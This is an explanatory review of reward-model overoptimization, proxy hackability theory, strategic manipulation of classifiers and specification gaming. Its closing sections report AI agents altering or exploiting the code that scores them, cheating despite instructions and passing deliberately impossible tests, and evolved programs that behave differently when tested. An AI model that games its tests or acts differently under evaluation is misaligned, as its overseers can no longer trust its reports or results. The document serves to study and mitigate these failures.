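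At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the non-thinking judges did on a fixed set of human-written stories. The researchers then used both kinds to train policies. At each step, a policy wrote two stories for each of many prompts, a small judge chose one from each pair, and a version of DPO updated the policy based on those choices. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the policy's stories so the gold judge could rate its progress.

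The ratings are in Elo points, a scale from chess. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 that the judge will prefer the higher-rated policy's story, and a 100-point lead means a chance of about 64%. The table gives the difference between the best rating a policy reached with an answer-only judge and the best it reached with a thinking judge of the same size.

| Policy (billion parameters) | Judge (billion parameters) | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
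|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judges produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, and the interval excludes zero in five of these. The average lead was 126 points, enough for the gold judge to prefer the answer-only policy's story about two times in three. However, each setting had only one training run of each kind, and the intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

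Proxy and gold ratings diverged especially clearly in one run, where a policy with 4 billion parameters trained with a thinking judge of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the thinking judge would prefer a story from the step-460 policy to one from the step-320 policy about 72% of the time, while the gold judge would do so only about 15% of the time.

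Single ratings are noisy, though. Ten steps before the end, the same policy's gold rating was still 577. The highest of 47 noisy ratings will tend to be too high, for the reason Smith and Winkler gave, so part of any drop from a peak is due to noise. But a fall of 300 points is large compared with the average drop from peak to final rating, which was 130 points for thinking judges and 60 for answer-only ones.

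### Accuracy on the wrong stories

The result weakens the suggestion that a reward model's error on held-out comparisons determines how well it withstands optimization. Rafailov and colleagues had already found that, among models of the same size trained with DPO and its variants, the accuracy of a policy's implicit reward had no discernible relation to the quality of its summaries. Raychev and colleagues also compared checkpoints of one thinking judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% at 250 steps to 82.3% at 300 steps, but training with the earlier checkpoint produced a better policy.

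A likely reason is that the test and the training use different stories. A judge's accuracy on human-written stories does not measure how it will treat the stories that a policy learns to write under its influence. Even on the same stories, two equally accurate judges can make mistakes on different pairs, and some mistakes change the policy more than others. Raychev and colleagues offered these only as possible explanations because they did not measure either effect.

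Larger judges were generally better for training, as larger reward models had been in the earlier experiments. With the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, the best results came from a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge. With a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies were still near their best when the record ended. This could mean that larger policies start exploiting a judge's faults sooner, which Gao and colleagues had expected but not found. But they measured the peak in KL divergence, which isn't equivalent to a count of training steps.

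Stronger optimization helped in a separate series of runs with an answer-only judge. Raychev and colleagues reduced β from 0.1 to 0.002, which let the policy move further from its starting point, and the smallest value produced the highest gold rating. The runs may have ended before the gold rating peaked.

The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, which seriously confounds the comparison. The answer-only judges may also have had an advantage because the gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, Qwen3. To check, the researchers used a different, much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the best-rated policies. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, too close to half to clearly favor either policy. No people rated the stories.

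None of these ratings could capture repetition across a policy's stories. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with an answer-only judge of the same size began 94% of its stories with the same line. A judge cannot detect this when it compares only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt.

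## How much optimization a proxy can bear, and what raises the limit

In most of these experiments, optimizing the proxy raised the true objective at first and then lowered it. The simplest remedy would be a proxy that engineers could optimize as hard as they liked without ever lowering the true objective.

### Is any proxy safe at every strength?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, called a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective, not counting ties. If no such pair exists, a change in policy that raises the proxy never lowers the true objective.

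In one example, a household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. The proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. To raise its proxy score, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the most the owner can lose is the 1 point for the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth more to the owner.

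The first proxy also fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores the first policy higher, at 1 to 0.9, but the owner prefers the second by 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies can randomize freely and the true objective doesn't score them all equally, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true objective does and those that give every policy the same score.

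The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two reward functions weight these frequencies differently, some small adjustment to the frequencies will raise one total and lower the other. Ruling out bad policies doesn't prevent this, since the theorem still holds among policies within any fixed margin of the best one. It also holds among nearly deterministic policies.

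If the robot must instead choose from a finite list of policies that behave differently, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. One can find it by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, stopping before any pair switches order. But training can shift a language model's probabilities by arbitrarily small amounts, so its possible policies don't form a finite list.

The theorem rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict failure. In best-of-n sampling with independent normal error, the proxy ranks many pairs of outputs in the wrong order, yet the average true value rises with every increase in n. Skalse and colleagues conceded that their definition was arguably too strict. It counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, such as, in their example, a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, and training is unlikely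 to find such policies.

### How much a safe proxy would have to contain

If imperfect proxies always misrank something, how much information about the true objective is enough to avoid disaster under extreme optimization? *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two kinds of ignorance. A robot controlled by an untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world to get it. In the paper, performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between what these two robots would achieve.

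Their simplest model has a long list of outcomes, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Circumstances make only some outcomes attainable. The agent knows which ones and brings about the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The designer, however, must fix the proxy without knowing the circumstances. If a given outcome is attainable with probability q, the proxy needs a safe outcome near the top of its ranking for each of about 1/q different situations. For the agent to end up safe with probability V, the proxy must contain at least

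(1/q) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

bits of information about the true objective, where s is the share of outcomes that are safe.

If one outcome in 1,000 is safe and we want an even chance of safety, the bracketed term is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs about 4 million bits if each outcome is attainable in one situation out of a million, and about 4 billion bits if each is attainable in one out of a billion. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least that many comparisons.

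Marklund and colleagues suggested much larger figures for a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. In their example, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes. But the bracket measures the number of bits needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far smaller than the number needed to describe one. That number would reach terabytes only if safe outcomes were extraordinarily rare.

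The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. The researchers relaxed this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. They argued that the requirement would stay large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. This seems doubtful for broad groups. For example, there are many ways to keep the lights on, and a capable agent could probably find at least one in nearly any situation, which would make 1/q close to 1. The result is therefore most worrying for objectives that generalize poorly from one situation to another.

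A second theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, some proxy optimized at some sufficiently weak level will do better than an uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. The proof doesn't show how to find that level. Both results assume that the designer fixes the proxy once, so they don't cover schemes that keep updating it, such as the relabelling that Gao and colleagues considered.

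### The geometry of the turning point

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied where optimization starts to do harm, using decision problems small enough to solve exactly. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, a grid with a cliff along one edge, branching trees, and randomly connected networks of up to 512 states. For each problem they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then made ten proxies by mixing the two in different proportions. They optimized each proxy at increasing strength and recorded the true reward.

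The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, counting any fall, however small. This share depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so we can't use it to estimate how often real proxies fail. The drops were smaller when the researchers trained agents to give most weight to immediate rewards.

Their geometric explanation represents a policy as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. All possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Optimization moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward also rises until the point reaches a face of the solid. The point then has to move along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy.

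Suppose the proxy points straight up and the true reward points 60 degrees to the right of it. Each unit of upward movement raises the true reward by cos 60°, or 0.5. The point being optimized then meets a sloping ceiling and slides up it, 50 degrees to the left of vertical. Each unit of movement now raises the proxy by 0.64 but lowers the true reward by 0.34, because the movement is at 110 degrees to the true reward. If the ceiling had sloped up to the right, the true reward would have kept rising. Whether optimizing a proxy does harm can therefore depend on the environment.

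This also shows when to stop optimizing. If the true reward lies within θ degrees of the proxy, and the current movement makes an angle φ with the proxy, then the movement is at most θ + φ degrees from the true reward. It can't lower the true reward while that sum is below 90 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues built an early-stopping method on this geometry and proved that it avoids the drop in true reward. No drop occurred in their tests, but the method gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average. It loses this much because it must stop early enough to be safe for every possible true reward within θ degrees of the proxy, even though most of them would have kept rising with further optimization. Using the method also requires knowing θ, or at least an upper limit on it.

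### Abrupt drops

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that the true objective may not decline gradually, in which case a stopping rule based on observed performance would work less well. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: directing some of the cars on a highway, setting restrictions during a COVID epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained policies of different sizes on each proxy, with parameter counts that varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand depending on the task.

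| Task | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
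| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the best-known case, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. The objective was to keep commutes short, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small policies merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Policies above a certain size stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped cars could not complete their commutes.

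In the epidemic task, larger policies imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restriction low, but the restrictions began when the public could see little sign of infection. Whether this is a failure depends on the weight given to political cost, which the simulated true reward included and the proxy didn't.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability through fineness of control and training time, not just model size. In the traffic task, giving a policy finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although they did not include this proxy among their five failures. In most of the nine cases, the proxy was strongly and positively correlated with the true reward.

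These jumps differ from the smooth curves for reward models, but the two kinds of experiment measured different things. Gao and colleagues averaged over many prompts, and the top-ranked reply to a single prompt could change abruptly from good to bad. If these changes happen at different values of n for different prompts, the average will decline smoothly. The traffic policy repeats one decision for every car on the ramp, so averaging doesn't smooth out the jump. Pan's experiments also compared separately trained policies of different sizes, while Gao's best-of-n experiments used one fixed policy. A larger driving policy may learn a strategy that a smaller one can't represent.

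The difference affects how far a forecast can be trusted. Gao's formula correctly predicted gold scores at sixty times the sample size used to choose it. A curve fitted to the small traffic policies would not have predicted that the next larger policy would park cars on the ramp.

### Buying a higher limit with data

Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak in Gao's experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one. They concluded that the attainable gain grows roughly like

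√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence that the engineers allow. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

Their model treats choosing a reply as choosing among normally distributed draws. Each possible reply has a true value with standard deviation σ, and each is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. They proved that the average gain can't exceed

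σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K arises because a divergence of K nats is roughly equivalent to picking the best of e^K replies, and the best of that many normal draws lies about √(2K) standard deviations above the average. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other reply, so even a method that used them perfectly could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM.

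To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues compared every pair among about √(2M) replies, which uses all M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. A policy can then choose the highest-ranked reply that suits the prompt. It has fewer replies to choose from, but the gain depends only on the logarithm of their number, so it is smaller by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large.

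If p is 1%, the upper limit on the gain is 2.3 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 4.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data doesn't quite double the limit. Doubling it from 4.2 would take about 6 × 10^16 comparisons.

The researchers tested the data half of the formula with a setup like Gao's. The 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of replies to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached. The table gives R², the share of the variation in these peaks that each formula explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

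| Proxy (billion parameters) | Labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Exact | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

(In the noisy runs, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's real preference.)

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. The two are hard to tell apart because log M only goes from 6.4 to 12.6 over the experiment, and in that range √log M is almost linear in log M. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies.

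Collecting more data is a slow way to make optimization safer under either formula. A team that went from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need 150 million to get the same improvement again if the peak follows log M, and about 1.2 billion if it follows √log M. The useful amount of optimization also grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence budget of about log(pM), which rises by only 2.3 nats with every tenfold increase in data.

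That recommendation goes a little further than the proof. The theorem limits the gain but doesn't show that the true objective falls once the budget exceeds log(pM). The proxy in the proof scores each reply at its expected true value given the data. Optimizing such a proxy harder can waste effort but can't reduce the average true value. The fall that Gao measured must come from faults in trained reward models that this ideal proxy doesn't have.

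The experiment also increased M by adding prompts while keeping 300 comparisons per prompt, so it measures the benefit of more varied data. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts might help less. Nobody has tested the formula with human labels or with reinforcement learning.

### Several indicators at once

If more data of the same kind brings such slow progress, a different kind of measurement might do better. Campbell wrote that many commentators, including himself, assumed that using several indicators, "all recognized as imperfect", would reduce corruption. He added that Ridgway doubted this in a 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures.

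Machine-learning researchers have tried a version of Campbell's idea by training several reward models on the same task and giving each output the average or the lowest of their scores. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

A calculation with normal errors shows why one might expect both. In the earlier case, true value and error each have a variance of 1, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average true value of 2.3. Averaging five reward models with unrelated errors cuts the error variance to 0.2 and raises the average true value to 3.0. If half of each model's error variance instead comes from mistakes that all five share, the error variance falls only to 0.6, and the average true value rises to 2.6. Even an unlimited number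 of such models would raise it only to 2.65, whereas a score without error would give 3.24.

Taking the lowest score has the same limitation. In Gans's example, the reward model scored the rare bad output C at 0.64 and the good output A at 0.62. A second reward model that scored C below 0.62 would remove C's lead, as long as it scored A at least 0.62. But if both models had learned from people who rewarded the same spurious feature, they would probably both overrate C.

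Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many mistakes, including every mistake made by the people who judged them. Adding more such models would not have helped the evaluators in Wen's experiment, who accepted wrong answers because the arguments sounded right. So Campbell's hope is reasonable when the indicators fail for different reasons, but Ridgway's doubt applies when they fail together, as these reward models probably would.

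Several indicators can also leave out the same thing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem applies no matter how many attributes the proxy includes, as long as it omits one that competes with them for resources. And someone has to decide how much weight each indicator gets. OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered users even though OpenAI used several reward signals.

### Penalizing the right kind of distance

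An ensemble protects only against faults on which its members disagree. A more ambitious approach is to protect against the proxy failing under any true objective that fits what the engineers know about the proxy. The starting point is *Correlated Proxies* (2024), in which Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan assume that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation r over the situations and actions that a trusted reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the reference policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse's, and it is closer to what a user would notice.

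*Correlated Proxies* also replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = the average of (μ(x)/μ₀(x) − 1)², over cases x drawn from the reference policy

Here μ₀(x) is how often the reference policy encounters x, a combination of situation and action, and μ(x) is how often the new policy does. Comparing these frequencies catches changes that a comparison of single actions could miss. For example, a driver who makes one wrong turn but otherwise behaves normally soon ends up on different roads.

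Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case exactly. Put both rewards on a scale where they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and let m be the new policy's average proxy score. Then

gain in true reward ≥ r·m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

To see why, split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The first part is certain to contribute r·m. The remainder is unknown, and in the worst case it is lowest where the new policy has put extra probability. χ² measures the whole shift in probability, and m² is the part of it that the proxy accounts for. The rest, χ² − m², might lower the true reward.

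To apply this bound to best-of-n, we can assume that proxy scores are normally distributed and that their correlation with true value is 0.71, as it is when true value and error have equal variances.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if the error is independent and normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
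| 10 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 1.54 | 0.12 | 1.09 |
| 13 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 1.67 | −0.04 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 499 | 3.24 | −13.3 | 2.29 |

The guarantee is strongest at n = 3 or 4 and disappears at n = 13. With a correlation of 0.9, it would last until n is almost 60. Below these limits, no pattern of error consistent with the correlation can make selection harmful on average. Selection may still help a great deal beyond them, as the last column shows, but the correlation alone is not enough to guarantee it.

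The chi-squared penalty also closes the gap that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. One policy in their construction was only 0.0003 nats from its starting point, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100 million. (Chi-squared divergence is closely related to one of the Rényi divergences that Zhang and colleagues used against heavy-tailed scores.)

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximize this worst case directly. In five simulated environments, their policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier chi-squared penalty. That comparison favours their method because it scores policies on the quantity the method maximizes, but they also reported higher average rewards and less variation over a wide range of correlations. A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which lets engineers see which features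 the worst case depends on.

Two assumptions limit how useful the guarantee is. The first is that engineers know r, which they can estimate only by judging a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the true standard. The second is that the new policy does only things the reference policy sometimes does. The correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be for behaviour the reference policy never produces, but a policy confined to familiar behaviour can't find a radically better solution.

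### An evaluator outside the training

Campbell saw some hope in institutions. He noted that an outside evaluator had exposed the contractors at Texarkana, and that the Seattle Teachers' Union had acted as the watchdog in a later American trial of paying contractors by results. He wanted reformers to study what had helped people uncover such corruption and to build it into the system.

The nearest equivalent in machine learning is a score that never enters training. Gao's experiments used the gold model for this, and Wen's used checks of correctness. Pan and colleagues proposed another outside check, a detector that compares a new policy with a trusted one of moderate performance and flags behaviour that looks aberrant.

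An outside score is useful only if it doesn't share the proxy's faults. OpenAI's user test of the GPT-4o update shared them because it relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the training.

Developers also optimize against an outside score whenever they use it to make a choice. For example, if the 47 rated versions of a policy in Raychev's experiment had all been equally good, the highest rating would have been too high by about 2.2 standard errors on average. Developers can correct for this overestimate by using one set of judgments to choose a version and a fresh set to report how good it is.

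## Scores raised without doing the task

The police officers and contractors in Campbell's examples knew that someone was judging them by a number, and they could see how to raise it without doing the work. Machine-learning researchers speak of specification gaming, or reward hacking, when a system scores well on the stated measure while defeating the measure's purpose. The systems in the early cases, however, had no awareness of being judged. A search procedure tried many behaviours and kept those that scored well, which sometimes included one that would count as cheating if a person did it.

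If search alone is enough to game a measure, even simple systems can game it without understanding it, and keeping the measure secret does not protect it.

### What blind search finds

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing. The trained agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20% higher than human players.

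The agent begins by steering more or less at random, and training makes the steering that happens to hit targets more likely. Nothing in this training represents a race, and circling in the lagoon earned more points than finishing the course, so the agent learned to circle.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) classed the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make the real goal easier to learn. A shaping reward can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based", which means that every position has a number Φ and each move is rewarded by Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). Over a whole route the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start), so a lap that ends where it began gets a total reward of zero. If Φ were the distance along the course, the boat would lose on the way back whatever it had gained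 on the way out. The targets, by contrast, reappear and give the boat more reward on every lap.

Krakovna and colleagues collected about 60 cases of systems that scored well without doing the intended task. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. In another, people watched through a camera and judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The same kind of search can also find admirable solutions, such as the move that surprised expert Go players in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues placed all of these results on one spectrum and conceded that they had no objective way to separate the good surprises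 from the bad.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) gathered older cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* and linked them explicitly to Campbell's and Goodhart's laws. Digital evolution copies programs with random changes and lets the best-scoring ones produce the most offspring. GenProg, which uses this method to repair faulty software, scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. Plainly broken programs suddenly began getting perfect scores because one candidate had deleted the files, and the test gave every program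 a perfect score when the files were missing.

Charles Ofria wanted to study how well small self-copying programs, which he treated as organisms, tolerated mutations, without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying whenever they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying, but only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test.

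Ofria's procedure removed every fast mutant that the test could detect, leaving only the fast mutants it missed. Given enough random variation, a filter like this will produce organisms that look as if they know about it, and whose behavior would be deception in a person.

The adversarial variant requires an agent with aims of its own, so it fits these cases poorly. The boat had no aim apart from the score and no concept of a judge. Its failure is better described as extremal, because points tracked racing well enough when people played normally, and people don't normally circle in a lagoon. A random edit caused the file deletion, although it looks like tampering with evidence. Ofria's organisms come closest to the adversarial variant, since their behaviour depended on whether they were being tested.

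*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tested two standard learning agents of the time in a set of small test worlds. Both learned to earn the visible reward well but did badly on a separate measure of what the designers intended. The researchers had expected this, because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with a difference between the visible reward and the designers' intent.

These collections share a weakness with Campbell's evidence. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, which researchers had sent in because something surprising had happened. Nobody counted the experiments in which a simple score worked. The stories also differ in how easily researchers could repair the score. GenProg produced correct programs once its users corrected the tests. But a group of physicists who used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon first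 got a solution with all the atoms at a single point. They patched their energy model, got another physically impossible answer, and gave up the collaboration.

### People who adapt to a classifier

People who know that a model will score them can change the attributes it uses. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their attributes. Contestant then sees the rule and may alter his attributes at a known cost. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it based on their original attributes.

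Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but parents who know this can buy books nobody reads. Suppose that children from homes with more than 100 books do well, and that parents will buy books to gain admission only if they need fewer than 40. If the school sets the bar at 100, every family with more than 60 books will buy enough to pass, and the school will admit many children it meant to reject. If it sets the bar at 140, only families that started with more than 100 books will buy enough to pass. The school then admits the right children, although all their families now own at least 140 books.

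Hardt and colleagues showed that this works for a broad class of costs, which they call separable. Moving from attributes x to attributes y then costs

max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x))

where c₁ and c₂ can be any functions. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant will move to an accepted y if this cost is below 2. He therefore gets in whenever c₁(x) is greater than L − 2, where L is the lowest value of c₂ among accepted attributes. Whatever rule Jury publishes, the people it ends up accepting are simply those with c₁ above some cut-off. Jury only has to choose the cut-off, which it can do well from a moderate number of examples even when the true rule is too complicated to learn efficiently.

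By the same argument, no published rule can be more accurate than the best cut-off on c₁, so Jury depends on attributes that are hard to fake. If those attributes are poor indicators of merit, every rule will be inaccurate. Hardt and colleagues proved that for general cost functions, even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable to find, under a standard assumption in computer science.

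They tried the method on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for reviews of places. Half of the posts were spam. They set by hand how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a post. A spammer loses a lot by removing a web address, which is often the point of the message, but very little by changing the number of words. When spammers were assumed to game the classifier even slightly, the method classified posts more accurately than a standard classifier that ignored gaming, and it kept this advantage when the assumed losses were somewhat wrong. However, the researchers calculated how spammers would respond and did not test the method on actual spammers.

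### Goodhart's second look

Hennessy and Goodhart's 2023 model replaces accept-or-reject decisions with a numerical prediction, such as a credit score. A statistician announces the coefficients of a regression fitted to unmanipulated data, and each applicant then chooses the manipulation that maximizes their predicted score minus the manipulation's cost.

Suppose an applicant can change a characteristic by an amount a at a cost of (c/2)a². If the characteristic's coefficient is β, the change raises the prediction by βa. The applicant does best where the marginal gain, β, equals the marginal cost, ca, so he chooses a = β/c. This raises the prediction by β²/c and costs him β²/(2c). With two characteristics whose coefficients are 2 and 1, and c = 5, every prediction is 1 point too high and every applicant spends 0.5.

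This overstatement, which Hennessy and Goodhart call Goodhart bias, is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Statisticians commonly use ridge regression to limit that sum and so avoid fitting noise in the data. A tighter limit also reduces Goodhart bias.

A more direct remedy is to subtract 1 point from every prediction, which makes the predictions as accurate as they would be with honest data. But applicants keep manipulating, because anyone who stopped would lose 1 point and save only 0.5. They all end up worse off, and none gains relative to the others. A statistician who cares only about accuracy has no reason to consider this waste, so she penalizes large coefficients less than a planner who counted the applicants' losses would.

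If costs depend on the percentage by which applicants inflate a characteristic, the statistician has to adjust the slope instead. Suppose the honest coefficient is 3 and c = 4. Applicants would respond to a coefficient of 3 by inflating the characteristic by 75%, so it would contribute as if its coefficient were 5.25. If she announces a coefficient of 2, they inflate it by 50%, and the effective coefficient is 2 × 1.5 = 3, as she wanted. Some negative coefficients have no such solution. For other kinds of cost, Hennessy and Goodhart propose a general procedure that applies Lucas's remedy from the 1970s to machine learning. For each candidate set of coefficients, the statistician works out how people would have manipulated the historical data in response, then chooses the coefficients that predict best after that manipulation.

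They also found that averaging models helps. Suppose one model gives a coefficient of 2 to one characteristic, and another gives 2 to a different one. With c = 5, either model alone would lead each applicant to spend 0.4. Averaging the two models gives each characteristic a coefficient of 1, so each applicant would spend 0.2. This supports Campbell's hope that using several imperfect indicators would help, at least when they rely on different things.

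The article opens with Goodhart's sentence about regularities collapsing, but in its model the regularity only shifts, by an amount that the statistician can calculate and remove. This correction depends on all applicants facing the same known costs of manipulation. If some can manipulate at lower cost than others, subtracting the same amount from everyone penalizes those who manipulate least. Hennessy and Goodhart cite other work in which such differences make the bias impossible to remove. The article is purely theoretical and has no data on how applicants behave.

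### Agents that can reach the scorer

A language-model agent can run programs, edit files and work through a task over many steps. Its training text includes a lot about tests, graders and cheating. In programming tasks, the scorer is often a program, sometimes one the agent can read. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that designers commonly assume an agent's actions can't affect its task specification, and that this assumption fails once agents act outside a closed simulation.

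In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that recent models had altered or exploited the code that scored them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that has long warned about advanced AI, reproduces some of METR's figures. The rate of cheating was 80% with the original instructions and 95% when METR added a request to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. The rise may be due to chance, but the request evidently didn't reduce cheating.

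*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* compared five models in four scenarios, most of them adapted from tests by METR and Palisade. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often despite instructions not to, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models were also quite sensitive to changes in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a single prompt, judged what counted as cheating, so it was in effect judging itself as well as the other four models.

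A clever shortcut can be hard to distinguish from a cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini avoided most of this problem in ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks published in 2025. They took existing tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written description, so any program that passes must violate the description. On one version of the benchmark, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks.

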